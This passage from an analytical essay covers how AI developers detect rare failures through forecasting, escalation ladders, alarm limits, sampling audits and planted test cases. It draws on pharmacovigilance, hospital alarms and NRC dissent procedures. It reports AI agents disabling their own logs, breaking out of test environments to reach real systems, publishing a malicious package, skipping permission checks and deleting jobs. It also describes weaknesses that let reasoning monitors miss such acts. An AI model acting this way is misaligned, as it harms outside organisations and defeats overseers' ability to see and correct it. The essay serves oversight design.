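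The scale of use also matters. If a model fails once in 1,000 trials, the best estimate for a million similar uses is 1,000 failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25 to about 5,600. Even 25 is alarming if a single failure is enough to cause serious harm. A perfect score is not very reassuring either, since a model with no failures in 1,000 trials could still fail up to about 3,000 times in a million. If the true rate is one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of revealing the fault, while a million uses would produce about ten failures.

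These figures apply only to uses that resemble the trials, and most people are not attacking the model. If one use in 10,000 resembles the attack that worked, a million uses include 100 such attempts, and the chance that any of them succeeds is about 10%. The share of uses that are attacks can rise overnight if someone publishes the working prompt and thousands of others copy it. A developer therefore has to estimate how often people will try the attack as well as how often it works.

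### Forecasting failures that a test did not show

A severity override can be triggered only after at least one failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to raise the alarm before the first one.

A model's replies vary, so it may refuse a prompt 999 times and comply on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In a test that tries each prompt only once, a model would usually pass whether that chance was 1% or one in a billion.

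They then use only the ten riskiest prompts in the test, because most of the danger comes from the extreme end. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. The statistics of extreme values suggest that, for large *n*,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *c* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from those ten prompts. In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 works once in 100 million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so the formula predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase:

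| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest one works | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² (1%) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ (10%) | Forecast |

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They gave it between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts and used it to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was off by a factor of about 250. The new method also erred more often on the side of caution, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

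Those tests measured the chance of getting one exact sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller and more realistic test counted any reply that contained a key term, such as an ingredient. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would work in more than half of attempts.

The team also studied instructions that businesses might give a model, such as to act as a health assistant. They forecast how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions under the worst of these instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no instruction in the test sample had made such answers more than 50% likely, which is when a developer would need the forecast.

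Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even if no single prompt is reliable. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same mixture, but attackers adapt to the model. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while a popular model handles billions. Errors this large make a forecast a poor basis for approving a release. A developer could still use it as a trigger, examining the riskiest prompts whenever the forecast for the expected number of uses exceeds a fixed level.

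### A ladder of responses

EMA's safety committee can take no action on a signal, keep watching it, ask for more data or a new study, change the leaflet, impose urgent restrictions or refer the medicine for a full reassessment. Most signals lead to one of the milder outcomes. In 2025, EMA staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the committee assessed 60 confirmed signals from EMA and national regulators. Of the confirmed signals, 26 led to new product information, 12 went back to routine monitoring, one led to a referral and 21 were still open at the end of the year.

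An AI developer could use a ladder with five steps:

| Step | What the developer does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the report and where it came from | Always |
| Watch | Names an owner, an indicator and a review date | The report is plausible, but there is nothing to test yet |
| Investigate | Repeats the test, reads the whole record and asks a specialist | The event is on the severity list, or a check is worth its cost |
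| Restrict | Limits a feature or an account, or delays a release for a fixed time | The evidence is incomplete, but the restriction is cheap and reversible |
| Halt or refer | Withdraws the model, or tells the police or a regulator | The evidence is strong, or the danger is too close to wait for more |

Severity alone can move a report straight to "investigate" but no further. Whether to escalate beyond that depends on how likely the harm is and how much harm the step itself would do, as in the earlier calculation of when to check and when to halt. The CDC could restrict RotaShield on incomplete evidence because a summer without the vaccine would do little harm.

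The highest level of escalation needs a fast route and strict entry conditions. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) gives companies three working days to notify regulators once they establish that a problem needs urgent attention. It also tells them not to overload this channel with less urgent information.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers decided not to, though OpenAI banned the account. Its threshold for a referral was a credible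 and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company told AP (2026) that it had found no credible or imminent planning.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack.

OpenAI defended its decision by pointing to the threshold, and there is a good case for a strict one. Suppose 10 of 100 million users will commit an attack like this, and nine of them first write about it to a chatbot. Suppose one in 10,000 of the other users, including novelists, gamers and angry teenagers, also writes something that looks just as bad. A company that referred them all would send the police about 10,000 names, and fewer than one in 1,000 would belong to a future attacker. The rest would lose their privacy, and police would visit some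 of them because of a story they wrote. Police would also have less time for the serious cases.

Critics thought the company should not have set the threshold by itself. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national standard on when AI companies must alert the authorities. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, told OpenAI in February that he expected changes and that the government would act if they did not come quickly. In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, and promised to work with all levels of government to prevent a repeat. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

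By the ladder's standard, OpenAI's early response was reasonable. The system flagged the account, people investigated it, and the company restricted it. The weakness was higher up, where the published accounts describe no step between banning the user and calling the police, although a threat can be credible without being imminent. In June the attack was still eight months away, so a rule requiring imminent danger was likely to miss it however good the reviewers were.

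As a middle step, the company might have asked a threat assessment specialist whether the messages mentioned a real person, a place or access to a weapon. A ban takes a tool away from a dangerous user, but it also stops the company from seeing whether the fantasies are turning into plans. The company could therefore also have kept a watch item open, with an owner who could check whether the same person came back with another account.

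Other organisations had information that OpenAI lacked. AP reports that the police had dealt with the user before over mental health, and The Decoder reports that the user had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. This is another hidden profile, with the facts spread over three organisations instead of four testers. A low-urgency referral, in which the company asks the police only to compare the report with what they already know, could bring such facts together. It would still expose the private conversations of many harmless people, so it would need strict limits on what the police could keep and do.

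None of this proves that a referral would have prevented the attack. The police might have found no grounds to act, and outsiders don't know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned that summer without any violence following. Anyone judging the June decision now has hindsight that the dozen employees lacked.

### What a watch item records

A watch item has to make sense to somebody who was not there when the report came in. Suppose that in one red-team session a coding agent switched off its own activity log and then finished the task. The record might look like this:

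| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | The tester's own description, with the full transcript |
| Origin | One tester, on 3 March, with no earlier report known |
| Possible harm | An agent could hide damaging actions; about 200,000 sessions a day give it the chance |
| Starting probability | 0.5% that this is a real fault in the model and not an accident of the test setup |
| Owner | A named engineer on the monitoring team |
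| Indicator | The share of sessions with an unexplained gap in the log |
| Threshold and response | A second independent case, or gaps in more than one session in 10,000: agents lose permission to change logging |
| Evidence against | 2,000 repeats of the task without a gap |
| Review date | 2 April |
| Decisions | The date, the decision and the reason, each time somebody makes one |

The owner should fill in the threshold and the evidence against before looking at new data, as with any trigger. The review date forces a decision to continue, escalate or close the item, so old items don't pile up.

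EMA requires a similar audit trail of dates, decisions and reasons. Its guideline also lists features that make a report more convincing, including symptoms that began at a plausible time, the absence of another likely cause, and symptoms that stopped when the patient stopped taking the medicine and returned when the patient took it again. The last of these applies well to AI. If the agent stops disabling the log when testers remove one sentence from its instructions, and disables it again when they put the sentence back, a single report has become a repeatable result.

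### When more reports arrive

The starting probability determines how much the next report should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule is simplest with odds. The odds after a report equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the report is if the fault is real than if it isn't. A probability of 0.5% is odds of 1 to 199. Suppose each report is ten times more likely if the fault is real.

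| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| One report | 10 to 199 | 4.8% |
| Two independent reports | 100 to 199 | 33% |
| Three independent reports | 1,000 to 199 | 83% |

With the costs in the earlier example, the first report justifies a check but not a halt, and the two together justify a halt. Neither report is convincing by itself, and a team that dismissed each one separately would never raise its probability estimate above 4.8%.

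The multiplication works only for independent reports. If ten colleagues forward the first tester's screenshot, the probability stays at 4.8%, because they would have forwarded it whether or not the fault was real. A report from a tester who went looking for the fault after hearing about it adds some evidence, but less than an independent report. If that report is only twice as likely when the fault is real as when it isn't, it raises the probability from 4.8% to 9.1%.

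This is the purpose of the "origin" field. A raw count of reports can greatly overstate the number of cases. At the end of 2025, EudraVigilance held 31.3 million reports about 17.9 million cases, largely because one case can produce several follow-up reports. EMA's reviewers remove duplicates before they count cases.

Failing to find a fault is also evidence, provided the tester tried the task. Suppose each tester who tries it has a 50% chance of reporting the fault if it is real and a 5% chance of reporting it by mistake, which gives the same factor of ten. Ten testers try it independently; two report the fault and eight find nothing. Each of those eight results multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Together they more than cancel the two reports, and the probability falls to about 0.3%. If the other eight never tried the task, their lack of reports is not evidence and the probability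 remains 33%. The record therefore has to include everyone who tried the task, even if they found nothing.

A failed attempt to repeat the result also lowers the probability, but often by less than people assume. If a check would find a real fault half the time and never raises a false alarm, a negative result halves the odds that the fault is real. After one report, this lowers the probability from 4.8% to about 2.5%, which is still five times what it was before the report. The owner should therefore keep the item open and look for a better test.

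## Measuring false alarms and misses over time

Open watch items and new reports both need someone's attention. When reports arrive faster than people can read them, the usual response is to raise the thresholds. Reviewers count false alarms as they work through the queue, so they notice when these fall. They won't notice a rise in misses unless they also search the reports below the thresholds, which otherwise go unread.

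### Alarms that people stop hearing

Hospitals have some of the best data on what too many alarms do to people. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. About 380,000 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 irregular-heartbeat alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

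In a study published in 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. On the ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms about a patient's condition needed no action, compared with 87% in intensive care. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm after more of these needless alarms in the previous two hours. A hectic shift could cause both the alarms and the delay, so the study doesn't prove that the alarms slowed the nurses down. But slowing down would be sensible when 99 alarms in 100 need no action, because running to every one takes time away from other patients.

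Missing a real alarm can be fatal. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. Betts had already argued that people stop responding to military warnings after hearing several false alarms.

For refineries and chemical plants, the British guideline EEMUA 191 and the American standard ISA-18.2 both treat about 150 alarms a day as acceptable for one operator and about 300 as the most one operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes count as a flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one. A single intensive care bed in San Francisco sounded more alarms a day than the 150 considered acceptable for an operator overseeing a whole section of a plant.

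The 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, shows why the limits are needed. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The control system displayed 87% of its alarms as high priority, so the label barely helped the operators decide what to deal with first. The usual recommendation is now about 5%. A severity override can become just as unhelpful if every team adds its own worst fear to the list.

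### From flags to people

An alarm limit for AI monitoring depends on how many flags a person can read. If a system raises 5,000 flags a day and a reviewer can handle 200, the developer needs 25 reviewers working each day, which requires a staff of 35 if each works five days a week. In an eight-hour shift, each flag gets about 2.4 minutes. If 1% of the flags are right, a reviewer sees two real problems and 198 false alarms a day.

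With only 20 reviewers, the backlog grows by 1,000 flags a day. After 30 days it reaches 30,000, and a new flag waits more than a week to be read. The number of flags closed, still 4,000 a day, doesn't show this delay, so the developer should also track the age of the oldest unread flag.

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026. It trains models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks, and its monitors flag environments in which a model could cheat. A person then had to judge each flag. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that faults had begun to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze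 it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs.

Besides the backlog, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. Any count based on the reviewers' decisions would have recorded those flags as false alarms. Measuring the false alarm rate properly requires a second person to reread a random sample of dismissed flags without seeing the first decision.

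### Ways to shorten the queue

Cutting alarms can work very well. Boston Medical Center reduced the audible alarms on one cardiology ward from 87,823 a week to 9,967, partly by changing heart-rate settings that went off for trivial reasons. AI developers have several ways to make similar cuts, and each can silence a true warning:

| Remedy | What it saves | How it can silence a true warning | Safeguard |
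|---|---|---|---|
| Merging duplicates | Staff read ten copies of one report as a single item | Two different faults look alike, and the second disappears into the first | Keep every report with its origin, and reopen the item when one adds a new detail |
| Alarm budget | Each source may raise only so many flags a day | The budget runs out during an attack, when more of the flags are right | Exempt the severity list, and sample whatever is over budget |
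| Expiry date | Old items close by themselves | The harm appears after the deadline | Require a named person to close each item and give a reason |
| Scoring sources by later outcomes | Staff spend less time on sources that are usually wrong | The best source for a rare harm is also usually wrong | Compare only sources that look for the same harm |

An alarm budget is safest when the developer keeps the threshold fixed and treats any overrun as sufficient reason to act. If the threshold instead rises to keep the total at 5,000 alarms a day, a quiet day and a day with a coordinated attack look the same in the statistics.

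Control rooms have a useful version of the expiry date. An operator can shelve a nuisance alarm for a fixed time, after which it comes back. But a watch item with an ordinary expiry date closes unless somebody objects. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the attack came eight months after OpenAI's system flagged the account, so a six-month expiry would have closed the item about two months before the attack.

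Scoring sources is fair only if the scores account for how rare each harm is. In the five-classifier example, the specialist caught 90% of the harmful conversations, but fewer than 1% of its flags were right. It would rank far below a classifier that is right half the time about a common harm. Low scores also tend to stay low, because a developer learns whether a flag was right only by checking it, and a low-scoring source gets fewer checks and so fewer chances to improve its score. Checking a random 5% of every source's flags would correct this.

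Another remedy is a second model that discards likely false alarms before a person sees them. Anthropic does this when it monitors its own staff's use of AI agents. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this second stage reduces false positives about 185-fold, and that researchers then read about 50 cases a week. In two cases, however, it also discarded most of the true positives. thezvi considers such losses probably tolerable if they are random but a real problem if they follow a pattern. A filter that discards 60% of true flags at random has only an 8% chance of discarding all of five flags about the same fault, but if it always discards flags about that fault, a person will never see one.

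Developers who retrain a classifier to flag less also need to measure what it has stopped catching. When Anthropic made the biology classifier for its Fable 5 model trigger on far fewer harmless requests, it verified that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful ones. A number would be more useful than "generally", because even a fall from 97% to 94% of harmful requests caught would double the misses.

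### When somebody floods the channel

A channel that accepts outside reports can fill up with worthless ones even if the developer's own sources use it responsibly. The project behind curl, a free data-transfer program used on billions of devices, used to pay people who reported security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text and that only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person team usually looked at each report, for half an hour or sometimes much longer. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Most of the senders were probably careless rather than hostile, but they could produce a plausible report with far less effort than the team needed to check it.

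Other floods are deliberate. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its internet rules and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted under invented names.

Anyone who wanted to bury a real report in a safety channel could flood it with false ones. Suppose staff can read 200 reports a day and normally receive 100. If an attacker adds 4,900 false reports and the staff choose 200 at random, each honest report has a 4% chance of being read. Reading one report from every sender before reading a second from anyone would fix this, unless the attacker uses thousands of names.

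The stricter defences can silence people too. Requiring a verified name would deter an employee who wants to stay anonymous, and requiring a reproducible example would exclude a tester who saw a fault once and could not reproduce it. A developer can avoid both problems by giving staff and contracted testers a separate channel that outsiders cannot flood. It can apply stricter rules to the public channel, store the excess reports and read a random sample of them.

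### The ozone readings that NASA kept

All these methods discard something, and a developer that doesn't store what they discard cannot find out later what it missed. The usual example is the Antarctic ozone hole, although NASA's software did not throw away the evidence, contrary to the popular account.

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. The October average had fallen from around 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone in a column of air, to below 200 by 1984. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the same region since late 1978. Its software kept readings below 180 units but flagged them as suspect, because nobody had reliably recorded such low values before.

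Members of the NASA team later explained that in 1984, while looking at the satellite data for October 1983, they noticed a sudden increase in flagged readings. The ground station at the South Pole had incorrectly reported about 300 units, which made the satellite's low readings seem wrong. The team eventually accepted the satellite's readings and submitted a paper to a conference in the summer of 1985, but the British group published first.

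When NASA's scientists reviewed the stored data, they confirmed the British result and found that the loss covered an area about the size of Antarctica, which one station could not have shown. If the software had deleted the suspect readings, the scientists would have had to wait for later Antarctic springs to map the loss.

The number of flags in one place and season alerted the NASA team, rather than any single reading. A developer can look for the same pattern by counting rejected signals by topic, model and customer, and starting a check when a count jumps. The South Pole comparison also shows the need to test the instrument used for a check before trusting a negative result.

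### Eleven months without a recorded flag

Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, ran from May 2025 to April 2026 without the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's article on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received none of the flags the classifiers would have raised.

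Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in everything the people had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not part of the reported sample |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
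| Everything else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts but weaker evidence about the red-teaming ones. The Next Web reports that Anthropic conceded that somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the job. Finding no bad transcripts in a random sample of 30 is consistent with there being as many as 34 among the 378. At 20 transcripts a day, one reviewer could have read the other 348 in less than four weeks.

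Anthropic could have noticed the gap without reading any transcripts. If the classifiers had flagged about as many conversations as the later search did, they would have produced around 100 flags a month, so the absence of any flags on a platform with 50,000 users should have suggested that the monitoring was broken. A developer can catch this kind of failure by recording how many items each classifier examines and flags on each platform, and having someone investigate when either number falls to zero.

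Anthropic concluded that other similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge, and it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security findings, describes another case with no record to consult. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this.

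Storing everything reduces privacy. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had opted out of data retention, partly because it detected several attacks made through compromised accounts only by comparing many requests over time. Thirty days of data would not cover an eleven-month gap. A developer could delete the conversations on schedule but keep the scores, the classifier's version and a note of whether it ran. With those records, someone could still find a gap years later, but could not check what people had said during it.

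### A search of 141,006 test runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because of this accident, Anthropic began two days later to review stored transcripts from 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have had internet access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that were found within a day. In six evaluation runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew the test machines were connected to the internet. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

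The review missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set of them. Anthropic discovered the set in August while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. Anthropic reported on 9 September that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several milder kinds of misbehaviour, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

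The review's count of 141,006 runs, though large, shows nothing about the runs left out. On 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about which dates, models and kinds of test the review covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. A report on any search should state which records the search covered, how the searchers chose them and what they left out.

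Casar also observed that the company gave no indication in its reply that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has acknowledged that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Random sampling would probably have missed these incidents too. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 12% chance of including at least one.

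### Sampling what the system discarded

Random samples are better at limiting how common an unknown problem can be. Suppose a system discards a million items in a month, and reviewers read 3,000 of them at random and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of the discarded items were harmful, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

If reviewers read 3,000 items chosen at random from a million discarded ones and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of the discarded items are harmful. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 5% chance of containing no harmful items. The limit still allows for 1,000 harmful items in the million. When the sample is a small share of the total, dividing 3 by the number of items read gives about the same limit. At 200 items a day, the audit takes one person 15 days. To lower the limit from 1,000 harmful items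 to 10, reviewers would have to read about 260,000 items, which would take one person 1,300 days.

Low sampling rates have the same weakness when a developer monitors live traffic. ai.rud.is lists the rates at which one of Anthropic's monitors samples AI use by the company's staff. In this list, a tool call is a step in which the model operates other software.

| Traffic | Share sampled | Occurrences needed for a 95% chance of sampling at least one |
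|---|---|---|
| Potentially impactful tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| All other traffic | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

Anthropic runs other monitors, so these figures don't describe its whole system. But they show why a low sampling rate is unsuitable for harms that matter the first time they happen. Even when the sample includes such a case, the monitor still has to recognise it.

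An audit finds more misses if reviewers sample most heavily where misses are likely. For minority warnings, that means sampling the discarded items that exactly one source flagged. Suppose 10,000 of the million items are in this group and 80 of them are harmful, while the other 990,000 include 20 harmful ones. A random sample of 3,000 from the million would include 0.3 harmful items on average. If reviewers instead read 1,500 from each group, they would find about 12 harmful items among those with one flag and probably none among the rest.

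They then have to weight the results, because the two samples represent groups of very different sizes. Twelve harmful items in the first sample of 1,500 is 0.8%, which implies about 80 in the group of 10,000. Dividing 12 by all 3,000 items read would give 0.4%, or 4,000 harmful items in the million, which is 50 times the weighted estimate. The second sample is still necessary because it is the only way to catch a harm that every source misses. Even if they find no harmful items in it, the 990,000 could still contain up to about 2,000.

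If the developer repeats the audit every month, it can also see whether misses are increasing. When the true average is 12 misses a month, the count reaches 20 by chance in about 2% of months. If the average doubles, the count reaches 20 in about 82% of months. A count of 20 is a reasonable trigger for investigating what has changed. The cause might be a new model, a retrained classifier or an alarm budget that is too tight. The reviewers have to use the same sampling method and definition of harm every month, or the counts will not be comparable.

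### Planted test cases

An audit of discarded items shows roughly how many warnings the system lost but not always where it lost them. To find that out, testers can plant cases with known answers in the ordinary traffic and follow each one. For minority warnings, they should choose harmful examples that one source is likely to catch and the others are likely to pass. An invented result for 200 cases might look like this:

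| Stage | Cases remaining | Share passing this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted in the traffic | 200 | |
| One source flags the case | 160 | 80% |
| The trigger puts it in the review queue | 120 | 75% |
| A reviewer opens it before it expires | 90 | 75% |
| The reviewer recognises the harm | 72 | 80% |

Only 45% of these warnings reach a reviewer and 36% lead to a correct decision, although no single stage looks very bad. With 200 cases, the 95% range for the 36% figure is about 29% to 43%. Hiring enough people to open every queued case in time would raise the share of correct decisions to 48%, while a better classifier would help only at the first stage. Reviewer errors also affect the audit, because if reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful items they read, finding none in a sample of 3,000 allows for about 1,250 harmful items in a million, not 1,000.

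Testers should send planted cases through every route into the system, including routes that seem safe. A single harmful biology request sent through Anthropic's contractor platform in June 2025 would not have been blocked, and nobody could have found its flag in the log.

Airport security already uses planted cases. Screening machines insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, partly to keep staff alert, because people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If testers plant too many cases, reviewers see harm more often and perform better than they normally would. In a daily queue of 5,000 flags with 50 real problems, planting 200 cases in one day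 would make harm almost five times as common. Planting ten a day for 20 days would give the same total with much less distortion.

Real incidents make good test cases too. Anthropic ran several of its safeguards on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set of monitors, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Simple planted cases without such reasoning might never have exposed this weakness.

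Some tests should come from people trying to defeat the monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Testers also need a private list of the planted cases, so that nobody reports a fictional attacker to the police or uses the cases as training data.

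Planted cases cover only the harms that somebody thought of. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Testers could not have planted that situation without first imagining it, so developers still need to read a random sample of what the system discards.

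## Giving dissenting staff a route to a decision

A discarded flag can stay in a log until somebody samples it, but an employee who disagrees with a decision has to reach a person who can change it. Boisjoly argued with managers who had stopped listening, and Rocha never sent his protest because he would have had to go over people's heads. A right to speak lets staff disagree without suffering for it, but nobody has to deal with their warning, even if everyone hears it. A duty to answer requires a named person to consider the disagreement and reply with reasons by a certain date.

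### How the nuclear regulator handles a differing opinion

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has let staff file formal disagreements since about 1980. It expects a conversation with a supervisor to settle most of them. If that fails, an employee can file a non-concurrence against a draft still under review, or a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted. The NRC (2023) set out these steps for a differing professional opinion in a management directive:

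1. An employee or contractor fills in a form explaining the disagreement.
2. If the issue looks urgent, or bears on a decision pending before the commissioners, senior officials can act on it at once.
3. The agency assigns the case to the head of an office or region, who consults the submitter and sets up a panel of employees who know the subject.
4. The panel reports, and the office head gives the submitter a decision with reasons. The goal was 135 business days.
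5. If the decision calls for changes, the office head sets completion dates and tells the submitter about any delay.
6. The submitter can appeal to the agency's executive director or the commissioners. The goal for an appeal was 77 business days.

The submitter has a say in who sits on the panel, gets reasons for the decision, and can appeal to someone outside the office. But the first decision can fall to the head of the office whose position is in dispute, and a case that went to appeal could take ten months even if everyone met the time goals.

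Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in July 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on recently studied faults nearby. The NRC rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September. Peck got a reasoned answer after 14 months, but the plant stayed open. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, waited far longer after objecting in the early 1990s to letting plants run with certain cracks in their steam generator tubes. In 2001, a group of the NRC's outside advisers reported that several of his concerns had merit and needed more research.

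NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Mike King, the executive director, said the NRC had been slow to resolve the cases and that many were "not all that safety significant". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes new reactors, had urged the agency to match its response to the safety significance of each case, and Congress had asked for much the same.

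In March 2026 the NRC cut its targets sharply:

| Procedure | Before | Target since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days in practice | 11–15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | Goal of 135 business days, often missed | 11–21 business days |

Some of the time saved comes from having reviewers work on a case full time instead of fitting it around their normal jobs, which seems a clear improvement. The agency tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which are disputes over drafts, and they took 7.5 business days on average. That is thin evidence that the process could settle an argument about earthquake faults in a month.

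The NRC now also ranks each case by safety significance and gives higher-ranked cases more resources. That is sensible when everyone agrees on what is at stake, but dissenters often dispute the significance itself, as Columbia's engineers did when they asked for pictures. Having a second rater from another office, and letting the dissenter contest the rating, would reduce the risk of ranking a serious warning too low. The agency also checks whether it has dealt with the same issue before, which avoids repeated work as long as new evidence on an old question counts as a new issue.

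The panels never took much staff time. If ten panels a year each occupied three people full time for 21 days, they would use 630 working days, or about two and a half full-time staff in an agency of more than 2,000. Delays to the disputed decisions are a bigger burden, and they make managers impatient with dissenters.

### Retaliation

A low number of filings may mean that staff rarely disagree, or that they are afraid to file. The NRC has repeatedly examined whether staff are afraid, most directly in a 2018 study of reprisals and the fear of them. Under its 2023 directive, reprisal is inappropriate, and the enforcement office may ask the inspector general how many reprisal complaints staff have made, how many led to investigations and how many proved justified. The panel that evaluated an earlier version of the procedure was not well placed to find the problem, because its members included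 four senior managers and only one union representative (NRC, *2002 Special Review Panel Report*, 2002).

Surveys elsewhere suggest that fear of retaliation is reasonable. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, asked workers who had reported misconduct whether they had then suffered retaliation. The share who said yes rose from 44% in 2017 to 79% in 2020. A jump that large makes it hard to know what the survey measures. Reporting misconduct is also more personal than disputing an engineering judgment, so the figures may not apply to technical dissent.

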